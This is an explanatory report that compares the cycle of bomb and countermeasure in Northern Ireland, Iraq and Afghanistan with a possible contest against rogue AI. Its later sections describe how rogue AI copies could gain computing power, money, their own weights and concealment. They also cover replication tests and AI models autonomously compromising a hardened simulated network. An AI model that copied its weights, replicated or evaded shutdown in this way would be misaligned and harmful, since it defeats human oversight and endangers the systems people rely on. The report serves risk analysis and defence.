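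The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on a political science blog, objects that the study covers too little of the violence. The study counts 440 fatal IED attacks in Afghanistan, about 2 percent of the bombs that had exploded or been found, which military records put at 21,000 or more. For Iraq it counts about 1,200 out of roughly 86,000, or 1.4 percent. These gaps matter a great deal for claims about how insurgents learn, because most of their successes and failures are missing. They matter less for predicting deaths, since non-fatal attacks happened almost every day and would have produced a flat curve.

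The post also objects that the model leaves out civilians, whose support both sides needed, and that the researchers barely tested other explanations. They had compared the pattern of deaths with timelines of elections, battles and troop surges and seen little connection. But that comparison did not account for the number of soldiers in each province, which matters because more patrols give insurgents more chances to kill someone, even if the insurgents learn nothing. In the researchers' defence, fatal days became rarer in Iraq after the American troop surge of 2007, so more troops did not always mean more deaths.

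Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who had studied similar data, offered another explanation in Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*. He thought that the number of militants, rather than their learning, determined how often they attacked. A group that doubles in size can attack twice as often with the same bombs, so fatality dates alone don't show whether a group has grown or improved.

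The choice of data also favours finding escalation. Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to fit a curve. For Iraq, the researchers used only the period before each province's turning point, after which the intervals generally grew longer. They had reasons for both choices, but the results describe places and times where violence was already getting worse.

Part of the relationship between b and τ_1 could come from how the curves were fitted. If chance makes a province's estimated first interval too long, its curve has to fall more steeply to reach the same later intervals. Long first intervals and high values of b would then tend to occur together even if the provinces were unconnected.

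The same formula can also describe a conflict with little adaptation. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson, 2018) applied it to American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, which became much more frequent and then less so. The paper attributed this mainly to American resources and politics, since the people under attack had no air defences. A high b therefore does not by itself show that one side is learning faster than the other.

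The study's comparison between weapons is more useful. According to Scientific American, insurgents gained an advantage more slowly with IEDs than with other attacks. The researchers took this to mean that the coalition "counteradapts to IEDs better than to other threats." The evidence is indirect, but it does not fit the popular picture of an army helpless against roadside bombs.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

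In the war in Ukraine, armies again returned to a physical link. Both sides use large numbers of small drones that pilots steer by live video. At first most relied on radio, so each side jammed the other's signals and changed its own frequencies in response. In 2024 Russian forces began using drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, and radio jammers can't block it. By 2025 both armies were using these drones widely.

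Armies had guided anti-tank missiles by wire for decades, but the new drones, which used the same idea, still took about a year to go from early use to wide use, even with factories and state funding on both sides. The dates are approximate because they depend on when people first noticed and reported the drones. A pilot can change frequency much sooner if the equipment allows it, so claims that drones adapt "in weeks" and "in a year" may both be true if they refer to different changes.

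The cable has drawbacks much like those of a command wire. The drone has to carry the spool, which leaves less capacity for everything else, and the cable can snag, break or lead soldiers back towards the pilot. Defenders have also put nets over roads and shot drones down at close range, which works against both radio and cable drones. Each army in Ukraine is both attacker and defender, so it can test its own drones against its own jammers before the enemy does. The IRA and the Iraqi cells would have had to capture a jammer first.

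## Which side led?

Leading can mean holding the initiative, causing or preventing harm without unsustainable losses or spending, or reaching a political aim. For years, the attackers in all three conflicts chose when and where to strike, but only the Taliban clearly got what they were fighting for. The British contained the IRA without destroying it. In Iraq, the insurgents were ahead until 2007, when many of them changed sides.

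| Conflict | Initiative | Harm at a bearable cost | Political aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | IRA at first, then increasingly the police and Army | IRA until about 1973, then the police and Army | Mostly Britain |
| Iraq | Insurgents until mid-2007, then the Americans and their Sunni allies | Insurgents until mid-2007, then the Americans | Neither the Americans nor the Sunni insurgents |
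| Afghanistan | Taliban, except during American offensives | Mixed, because American losses fell while Afghan losses rose | Taliban |

### Did the British contain the IRA?

Several figures support the view that the IRA kept outwitting the Army. *The science of fighting terrorism* (Van Dongen, 2015), a Leiden University dissertation on campaigns against six terrorist groups, cites a count in which the IRA needed 191 attacks to kill one soldier in 1970 but only 18 in 1984. IRA members also learned to handle explosives. Mistakes with their own bombs killed 31 of them in 1973, but only one or two a year in the late 1970s. In July 1997, less than two weeks before its final ceasefire, the IRA still mounted nine attacks in two days.

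The number of attacks per soldier killed is less reliable than it looks. *Annual Deaths in Northern Ireland, by 'Status' of Person Killed*, McKenna's compilation of police figures, records no soldiers killed in 1970, so the figure for that year may include the two police officers who died. Like the number of bombs per casualty, the ratio can also mislead, because a group that plans fewer attacks more carefully will improve it even if it kills fewer people.

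Deaths among regular British soldiers changed more clearly, falling from 103 in 1972 to 28 in 1974 and then staying at 14 or 15 a year until 1977. Hansard (1985) gives the same figures.

| Killed in Northern Ireland | 1971 to 1973 | 1975 to 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| British Army | 204 | 43 |
| Ulster Defence Regiment (locally recruited soldiers) | 39 | 35 |
| Police | 41 | 48 |

Regular soldiers became much safer, but local soldiers and police did not. Part of the difference comes from British policy, which gave the police the leading role from the mid-1970s and so put more of the risk on them. The Army's troop numbers had also peaked in 1972, and the IRA kept a ceasefire for most of 1975. Even so, total deaths across the three groups fell from 284 in the earlier period to 126 in the later one.

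Van Dongen argues that intelligence and arrests wore the IRA down. He examines whether each of ten kinds of counterterrorism measure produced its immediate result, such as arrests, and whether that result weakened the group. He concludes that four worked: intelligence; arrests and armed operations; a long-term commitment to stay; and the offer of a peaceful alternative. Attempts to win over Catholics mostly failed, and the security forces' use of excessive force drove recruits to the IRA.

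Between May and December 1973 the security forces arrested 1,798 IRA members, including 39 from its headquarters. Van Dongen thinks the organisation was close to defeat by 1974. It recovered by reorganising into small cells, then lost some of its best people in the 1980s. At Loughgall in 1987, soldiers who knew an attack was coming killed all eight IRA attackers. The men belonged to the East Tyrone brigade, whose share of the IRA's operations fell from 21 percent in 1986 to 9 percent in 1993.

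Nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many informers there were in the IRA. One estimate for 1976 to 1987 is one in every 30 or 40 members, while Ian Hurst, a former military intelligence official, put it at one in four. In an organisation of 400 people, those rates would mean about a dozen informers or a hundred. Press reports name five British agents in the IRA's internal security department, whose job was to catch informers. Information from agents let the security forces reroute patrols and move intended victims, so the IRA no longer fully controlled when and where it fought.

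The number of attacks the IRA gave up is better evidence of containment than the number of people it lost. One member guessed that 19 out of 20 operations had to be called off, and fewer than half of the attacks planned for the campaign in England went ahead. Gerry Bradley, an IRA member from Belfast, blamed helicopters ("The chopper destroyed us"), because IRA orders forbade members to leave a house while one was overhead.

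The IRA's membership seems to have stayed about the same after the 1970s, and Van Dongen does not claim that it became less skilled. But it could not escalate, and by the late 1980s some of its leaders had concluded that continuing the same campaign would not make Britain leave. This fits with the stories of clever new triggers, because the IRA's engineers could find a way past a jammer even while the organisation was carrying out too few attacks to win.

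Other writers give politics more credit. Van Dongen notes that many people regard Northern Ireland as a success for dialogue, and some scholars stress America's part in it. In 1994 President Clinton invited Gerry Adams, the leader of the IRA's political wing, Sinn Féin, to the United States. Adams could then show the hardliners what they stood to gain from peace. Van Dongen thinks the IRA's sense that it could not win mattered more. Talks had failed in 1972 and 1975, when the IRA's leaders still expected Britain to withdraw, and the terms they accepted in 1998 were close to a British plan of 1973. Both the plan and the 1998 agreement offered a local parliament, power shared between the two communities, and a role for the Irish government.

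An explanation based mainly on force does not fit the failure in 1975 well. According to a senior member, the IRA was then very short of people, weapons and money, yet it refused to compromise. By 1994 it was better equipped, but it stopped fighting. One change was that Sinn Féin had begun contesting elections in the 1980s and usually won about 10 percent of the vote, so it had votes to lose when a bomb killed bystanders. The collapse of the 1973 plan does not fit well either, because a strike by Protestant workers brought it down, and pressure on the IRA would not have prevented that strike.

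Arrests and informers probably convinced the IRA's leaders that they could not win, and elections and talks gave them a reason to stop. Britain came closer to its aim than the IRA did. Under the agreement, Northern Ireland would remain in the United Kingdom for as long as most of its people wanted, and 71 percent of its voters approved it. Britain's main concession was to let Sinn Féin into the talks before the IRA had disarmed. But reaching the agreement took almost 30 years, and van Dongen accepts that British methods helped to sustain the violence as well as contain it.

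### Why did attacks in Iraq fall after mid-2007?

American military deaths in Iraq fell from 126 in May 2007 to 23 in December, and civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 a month to about 500. The number of IEDs halved between March and October. *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012), the best quantitative test of the causes, concludes that violence fell so fast because of two developments, neither of which would have been enough alone.

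One was the "surge" of about 30,000 extra American troops, who began to arrive in February 2007. Their new commander, General David Petraeus, moved soldiers out of large bases into small posts among the population and had them patrol on foot. The other was the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes and insurgent groups turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. The Americans paid each fighter $300 a month to guard his own area. These fighters, known as the Sons of Iraq, numbered 100,000 by the end of the year. Many had been insurgents and knew where the bomb-making workshops were.

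Biddle and colleagues used military records of 193,264 violent incidents of all kinds between February 2004 and December 2008, and interviewed 70 officers who had served in Iraq. They identified when the Sons of Iraq started work in each of 38 areas, mostly from the interviews and otherwise from payment records. For each area, they compared the trend in violence over the three months before that date with the trend over the three months after. They expressed each trend as a percentage of the area's worst month so that they could compare quiet areas with violent ones.

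If the extra troops had been enough, violence should already have been falling quickly before the Sons of Iraq appeared. It fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month before they appeared and 5.8 after. In an area whose worst month had 100 incidents, that means about six fewer each month instead of two or three. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas. Of the other 14, Biddle and colleagues count only three as clear evidence that the surge was enough without the Sons of Iraq. The rest included areas with unusually many troops, areas with little violence to begin with, and three where violence peaked shortly after the Sons of Iraq formed and then dropped sharply. Biddle and colleagues estimate that at the earlier rate, violence would have been no lower when the surge ended in July 2008 than in mid-2006.

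The test has no comparison group of areas where the Sons of Iraq never formed. Most of the groups started in 2007, when violence was starting to fall across the country, so some areas would probably have improved anyway. The result holds for every period the researchers tried between one and twelve months, so it doesn't depend on the choice of three months, but a common cause could still explain both changes.

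Their historical evidence is at least as persuasive. Sunni groups tried and failed four times between 2004 and early 2006 to break with al-Qaeda in Iraq. In January 2006 al-Qaeda bombed a police recruitment drive organised by one of these groups, killing 70 people, and by the end of the month it had killed almost half of the group's founding elders. In 2004 the US had assigned a single team of a dozen soldiers to another tribe. The Sons of Iraq faced similar reprisals, but with far more American troops nearby.

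Minkov and Tikuisis (2017), in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, use the same kind of military records but argue that violence had generally peaked before the surge, which they call "an unnecessary gambit". The Awakening did begin before the surge. West (2007), drawing on visits to units in Iraq, reports in *Fighting a War We Don't Control* that 16 of the 26 major tribes in Anbar province had loosely joined forces against al-Qaeda by the time the surge began. But if violence peaked in late 2006, it fell little at first. In the areas that Biddle and colleagues studied, it was still at 97 percent of its late-2006 level, on average, when the Sons of Iraq appeared.

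Another explanation, that the killing stopped because militias had already separated Sunnis and Shiites by driving their victims out of mixed neighbourhoods, fits the evidence poorly. Much of the violence was in Anbar, which was almost entirely Sunni, and total incidents began to fall three months before sectarian killings did. The officers interviewed also said that once a mixed district of Baghdad became Shia, Shia militias moved on into Sunni ones. *Critique of "Testing The Surge"* (2012), from the blog Musings on Iraq, objects that this misreads the fighting in Baghdad as an unrelenting battle for territory, but the objection does not affect the evidence from Anbar or the order of events.

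The sectarian war may also have pushed Sunnis to side with the Americans. Small Wars Journal's *Why Did Violence Decline During the US "Surge" in Iraq?* lists the Shia victory among the main causes of the decline, and Sunnis who were losing Baghdad had good reason to want American protection. Biddle and colleagues accept that these losses probably influenced the Sunnis at least as much as how they fared against American troops. Their test cannot measure that influence because it starts from the date when each group changed sides and does not cover the reasons.

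A ceasefire removed another set of attackers in August 2007, when Muqtada al-Sadr ordered the largest Shia militia to stand down. Most EFPs, the most dangerous type of bomb, went to Shia militias, so the ceasefire probably reduced EFP attacks. Biddle and colleagues attribute the ceasefire to the surge and the Awakening, since Shiites needed a militia less once the Sunni threat faded, and American troops were free to turn on Sadr's militia. That is reasonable, but they interviewed coalition officers, who could not say what Sadr was thinking.

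The case for raids on bomb networks is hard to judge. Some writers believe that killing or capturing insurgent leaders had broken the insurgency by late 2007, but Biddle and colleagues mention this view only in a footnote and do not test it. The raids would also have depended on the Awakening, because former insurgents could tell the Americans whom to look for.

They did not test better equipment as an explanation either, and it explains the timing poorly, because the number of bombs itself fell and most MRAPs arrived later. Equipment may still have mattered by giving the United States more time. Biddle and colleagues think American political patience had nearly run out by mid-2007. If bombs had killed many more soldiers in 2005 and 2006, the United States might have left before the Sunni tribes changed sides.

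The Americans therefore took the lead in Iraq mostly through new allies and new ways of using troops. The political result was much less stable. The last American troops left at the end of 2011, and in 2014 the Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities.

### How much did a tactical lead matter in Afghanistan?

In November 2008 the House Armed Services Committee's investigators wrote that the United States was falling behind in the contest over IEDs in Afghanistan, where attacks were becoming more frequent and more lethal. The number of attacks jumped again from the summer of 2009, a rise that coincided with a Marine offensive in Helmand, according to *Pentagon Report Shows Huge Jump in IED Attacks in Afghanistan*. Some of the extra bombs were therefore a response to the American offensive, so a rising count does not prove that the Taliban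 had the initiative.

As American troops left and their casualties fell, Afghan soldiers and police took over most of the fighting. In January 2019 President Ashraf Ghani said that more than 45,000 of them had died since he took office in 2014. American casualty statistics did not include these deaths, so they could not show how badly the fighting was going.

Afghanistan also had no Awakening. Biddle and colleagues warned in 2012 that without one, extra troops would bring slower and more costly progress than in Iraq. American programmes there armed villagers to defend themselves, but unlike the Sons of Iraq, the villagers were not organised groups of former insurgents. They lacked inside knowledge of the insurgency, and recruiting them did not reduce the number of people laying bombs.

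In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw its troops. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, after much of the Afghan army had surrendered or gone home. Better protection against bombs would have done little to change the American decision to leave or most Afghan soldiers' unwillingness to die for their government.

Tactics still affected how long the Americans stayed. An IRA member told the journalist Tim Pat Coogan in the mid-1980s that the aim was to make the British "sick of the expense, the hassle, the coffins coming back to England". Lieutenant General Metz of JIEDDO similarly described IEDs as an attack on America's national will. Armour and jammers kept soldiers alive, which probably helped the British and American governments hold out longer. Britain used the time to reach a settlement that most people in Northern Ireland supported.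 The Americans held out for almost 20 years, but the Afghan government they backed could not survive without them.

### Did cheap bombs win by forcing expensive defences?

The House investigators worried that IEDs could become an economic weapon. JIEDDO had spent more than $2.3 billion to jam triggers as simple as two-way radios and garage door openers, and every new trigger or bigger bomb might require another expensive response. By late 2007 the agency had spent nearly $10 billion in total, which works out to roughly $120,000 for each of the 81,000 or so attacks in Iraq, not counting MRAPs. If the average bomb cost $500 (an invented figure), the defenders were spending about 240 times as much as the attackers.

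This comparison includes the parts of the bomb but not the people who made and laid it. In northern Iraq alone, American forces were killing dozens of suspected bomb-layers a week by the spring of 2007. The IRA had to put work into every attack it called off as well as the few it carried out, and thousands of its members went to prison. An insurgent group can replace these people, but experienced ones take years to train.

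The comparison also leaves out what the defenders' spending achieved. Rohlfs and Sullivan used a benchmark of $7.5 million per death prevented for armoured vehicles. By that benchmark, $10 billion would be worth spending if it prevented about 1,330 deaths. IEDs had killed about 2,000 Americans in Iraq by then, so the money was well spent if deaths would have been at least two-thirds higher without it. Nobody has shown that, but it is plausible, and counting prevented injuries would reduce the number of prevented deaths needed to justify the spending.

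MRAPs look worse on the same test, so the cost argument has some force against them. They cost $45 billion in total, or about $22 million per life saved, using the Pentagon's more cautious estimate of the number of lives saved.

Defences also let troops travel by road, a benefit that is harder to measure. Every American military vehicle leaving a base in Iraq or Afghanistan was supposed to be protected by a jammer. Without jammers, the Army would have had to fly far more of its people and supplies, as the British did in South Armagh, or stay inside its bases.

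Fear of bombs still restricted the Americans. West spent six weeks with eleven units in the autumn of 2006 and found that generals were setting the size of patrols and convoys, leaving junior officers little freedom to choose tactics. Biddle and colleagues add that big bases and patrols in vehicles made it harder to protect Sunnis who wanted to change sides. These effects don't appear in any budget, but they may have been among the bombs' most valuable results for the insurgents.

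High costs defeat a government only if it cannot or will not keep paying them. The IRA tried to impose such costs directly by bombing London's Baltic Exchange in 1992 and Bishopsgate in 1993. The first bombing did an estimated £800 million or more in damage and the second over £1 billion, far more than the attacks could have cost to mount. Britain did not change its terms, and some IRA members doubted that they could repeat such attacks often enough to make it do so.

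## How do AI systems and their defenders adapt today?

Just as a bombing campaign needs money, materials, skilled people and somewhere safe to work, a population of rogue AIs would need computing power, money, access to other people's systems and a way to stay hidden. There is no public record of such a population, so the evidence on how defenders would cope comes from tests of AI models, planning exercises and two security emergencies in late 2026.

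### What a rogue AI population would need

Computing power is the hardest thing for a rogue AI to do without. A leading AI model runs on servers full of specialised chips, which rogue copies would have to rent or take over. If one server rents for $16 an hour (an invented figure), 1,000 servers would cost about $140 million a year. The copies would have to earn or steal that money and move it through accounts that banks can freeze. Hijacked servers would be free, but their owners might notice that the machines had slowed down.

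The population would also need its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can stop every copy by cutting off access. Once someone, or the AI itself, has copied them elsewhere, nobody can take them back. Companies have already published the weights of many capable models. A population built from one of those would not need to steal weights, though it would start with a somewhat weaker model.

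| Need | Who could deny it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud providers, owners of hijacked servers | A rogue AI's account may look like any other customer's |
| Money | Banks, payment companies, police | Small sums in many accounts are hard to connect |
| Its own weights | Developers | Nobody can recall a copy |
| Access to networks | Software makers, security firms, network owners | Each owner has to install fixes separately |
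| Concealment | All of these, and governments | Each of them sees only part of the activity |

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this danger in 2024 in its "rogue replication threat model". According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, METR thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of rogue AIs. METR still gave low priority to a separate test threshold for replication, and focused on how well models adapt and act on their own. That choice makes sense if replication mostly means getting past one obstacle after another, because a model that is generally good at this will probably manage the specific steps.

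### Who would act against it

Developers have the best chance to act early. Many of their current measures target people who misuse their models. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. These measures would do little against a stolen copy, because whoever runs it can try to train the refusals away and has no account to restrict.

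If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be much worse. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), an article first published by Vox, describes some that RAND examined, including shutting down parts of the internet and building a "hunter-killer" AI to destroy the rogue one. Vermeer, who wrote the 2025 RAND paper, judged that shutdowns would severely disrupt essential services and probably still fail, because internet traffic can take so many other routes. A hunter-killer AI would be more precise, but nobody knows whether it would work, and it could itself escape control. He concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective against such a widespread rogue AI.

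This preliminary analysis covers the hardest case, so it has little bearing on a few copies running on one cloud provider's servers. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience that restricts what an AI could attack. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, emphasize an even earlier stage and urge governments to improve the security of model weights.

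Officials would also have to decide quickly what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to diagnose the attack and recommend a response to the president. Such an exercise can reveal confusion over who is in charge, but it can't show whether any of the tools participants choose would work.

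### Where replication tests stand

The main public test of replication is *RepliBench*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, introduced in 2025. It covers four abilities: obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a secure system, getting copies to run on new computers, and keeping them running for a long time. AISI identified these by working backwards from successful replication to what it would require. It divided them into 20 groups of tasks, with 86 tasks in all. The five leading models it tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving rapidly.

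Testing the components of replication separately is safer than letting a model attempt the whole process, but the scores are easy to misread. The website TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page gives a score of 68 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. If replication took four independent steps and a model had a 68 percent chance at each, it would complete all four only about 21 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent if its chance at each step were 95 percent. Moderate progress on each step can therefore greatly increase the chance of completing them all. Real steps are not independent, however. A model that can retry would do better than these figures, while a single task it cannot do could stop it completely.

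By spring 2026, TakeOverBench had gone 13 months without a new result, so the 68 percent figure applies to models far behind those of December. Other evidence suggests an upward trend. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found fast increases in self-replication abilities over two years of testing from November 2023.

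The most serious finding is in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which is based on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that the AI agents these companies use internally plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. Sustaining a large deployment is much harder than starting a small one, and public evidence is thinnest on RepliBench's fourth ability, keeping copies running for months while people try to remove them.

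### The December 2026 network test

Breaking into networks would help a rogue AI meet several of its needs. On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a test of AI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network to date. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built the network with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections and protective software on its machines, and nobody had deliberately left a way in.

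Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for it, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

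The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Astra results came less than eight months later.

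Protective software ran during the test, but no person or AI was there to respond to an alarm. The models never had to deal with someone disconnecting a machine or changing a password halfway through. The test therefore measures attacking skill and gives no direct evidence of how a contest against an active defender would go.

GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A security team working round the clock would have had most of a day to notice the faster model. But the time fell by almost two-thirds between the two models, so defenders can't count on having that long with later ones. An attacker could also make 100 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra for about $17,000.

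AISI lists several other reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In other respects the network may have been harder to attack than a real one, since it had no outdated equipment or careless users. AISI also thinks better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve these results.

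The result seems to conflict with *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier report by the security firm Irregular. Irregular judged that the model could find and exploit serious weaknesses in many systems but had not successfully attacked fully hardened targets. Both findings may be right, since Irregular and AISI probably mean different things by "hardened", and the router error made Zero Energy easier. Irregular also found GPT-6 Astra barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evasion (52 percent against 51), a skill that would matter much more against an active defender.

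OpenAI gives a model its most serious cyber rating, "Critical", if it meets either of two conditions. One is that the model can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI's test required nearly the same ability. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out the Critical level.

Tests by human attackers give some idea of what active defenders add. Teams from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, attacked two organisations that run critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Security staff at one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other noticed nothing. The teams eventually gained control of central systems at both, so the staff who detected the intrusion only delayed them.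 Two organisations are too few to give a rate, but the tests suggest that adding a security team to Zero Energy might not have reversed the result.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. In October its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Technical details leaked before the fixes were ready.

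PHP released the fixes on 21 October, but attackers had already started trying to exploit the flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an Amazon report of an attempt on 17 October. It is unclear whether whoever made it had seen the leak or had found a flaw independently. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached the security firm's decoy servers about 16 hours before the fixes.

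Some site owners seem to have taken their sites offline until they could install the fixes. Tsai also quotes the security company Malwarebytes, which wrote that websites in maintenance mode that day might be taking a precaution, and that owners had been warned to consider going offline until they could update. Closing a site is a crude defence, but an owner can do it in minutes without understanding the flaw.

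Reports differ on how large the attacks were. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 22 October that "mass activity" had begun shortly after the fixes appeared. OffSeq counted only nine source addresses in its first 48 hours. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation by 26 October, though attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers. These accounts are consistent if many people were probing for vulnerable servers but few were breaking into them. Decoys like OffSeq's also record attempts, not successes, and quiet theft may go unnoticed for months.

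What happened next is less certain. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the exploit as ravaging servers by 4 November. This is a stronger claim than SC Media UK's, but the headline doesn't give a number of victims. On 23 November, 33 days after the fixes, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route. The 33 days are not necessarily the attackers' response time, because defenders may have found the new flaw first and so had a chance to close it before anyone used it.

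How quickly the defenders responded depends heavily on the starting date. They released a fix four days after the first known attempt, but Ferreira reports that a small group of maintainers had known of the bug for two years, so most of the delay came before the emergency. Releasing a fix is also only the first step in getting it into use. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, yet Arghire noted in October that many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP. The official updates covered four recent versions of the language, but much older versions also had the flaws.

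AI could speed up both attackers and defenders in a race like this one. A model that helps maintainers find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker turn a leaked description of the flaw into a working attack.

### Weaknesses that take months to replace

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

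Defenders therefore had a head start that the PHP maintainers had lost to a leak. But the flaws are in the mathematics, so correcting a few lines of code will not remove them. Organisations have to move their systems to newer standards based on different mathematics that does not have these flaws. NIST, the American standards agency, had already prepared such standards to protect against future quantum computers.

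Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They had expected it to take several years. Even so, two rich companies with expert staff and early knowledge of the problem may need almost seven months from the announcement. Hospitals, local governments and makers of old equipment will probably need longer. If the weaknesses affect the encryption used for messages that someone has already copied and stored, the move can't protect those messages.

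Secrecy has drawbacks for defenders. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that nobody has said whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected. It also compares two government notices of 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA) wrote of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement by three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but not yet urgent for most people, but a clearer answer would have helped organisations decide how fast to move.

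The companies also can't know how long their head start will last. They warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. Two teams found weaknesses independently within months, so a third may not need years.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The argument that AI favours attackers rests partly on how freely each side can use it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a stranger's server loses very little. A hospital whose agent disconnects the wrong machine may harm its own patients, so it will want a person to approve such decisions, which takes time. Attackers can also choose among many organisations, and need only one that is slow.

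One argument that defenders have the advantage is that they control the software. They can search their own code before release, and a single fix can protect everyone who installs it. Developers can also give defenders early access to new models or, as in the cryptography case, early warning of what the models have found. Anthropic and OpenAI defend their own research on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Both companies have an interest in this argument because it also justifies building the models.

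Events in 2026 have weakened the more comfortable versions of both arguments. In April, a sceptic could fairly say that AI had beaten only a small, weakly defended network and that good security would still hold. Since Zero Energy, that has been much harder to argue, at least for networks that nobody is monitoring.

In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by September software makers had issued fixes at record rates and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. But on 24 November, according to Martin, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models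 or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

The details of the November warning are less worrying for defenders than its headline. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the AI tools gave them no ability that an ordinary attacker lacked, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Organisations that had installed their updates and protected their passwords were still fairly well protected, while those that had neglected these precautions without consequence had less time to catch up.

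A week later, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises its advice as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Installing the PHP fixes within hours would have blocked most of the later attempts, but not those made in the four days before the fixes were available. Reducing exposure helps even against flaws nobody has discovered yet, so it is more valuable than fast patching if AI keeps shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use.

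On the evidence so far, AI helps attackers most against organisations that update their software slowly, and helps defenders most where a few people control the software and can change it for everyone. The next models could shift the balance either way. Nearly all of the real attacks behind this judgement were directed by people who chose targets to make money or gather intelligence and who could be arrested.

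## How far do the bombing contests carry over to rogue AI?

Attackers in the bombing campaigns could revive a known method quickly, and defenders took a long time to protect everyone. Both lessons probably carry over well to rogue AI. The record is a poor guide to how many skilled attackers there could be and how capable they could become. Skilled bomb-makers were scarce, whereas an AI can be copied, and an AI could also become more capable by acquiring more computers, which no bomb-maker did.

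No published work seems to compare the cycle of bomb and countermeasure with a contest against rogue AI, so most of the comparison here is this report's own. The closest is a short passage in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), which likens rogue AI agents to insurgents because both are small groups that depend on hiding in a much larger population. Civilians who feel safe are more willing to inform on insurgents, and Chassang suggests training ordinary AI agents to recognise and report misbehaviour by others. That fits the history of the bombing campaigns, in which security officials valued informers more than any technology. But the passage doesn't cover how either side changes its methods.

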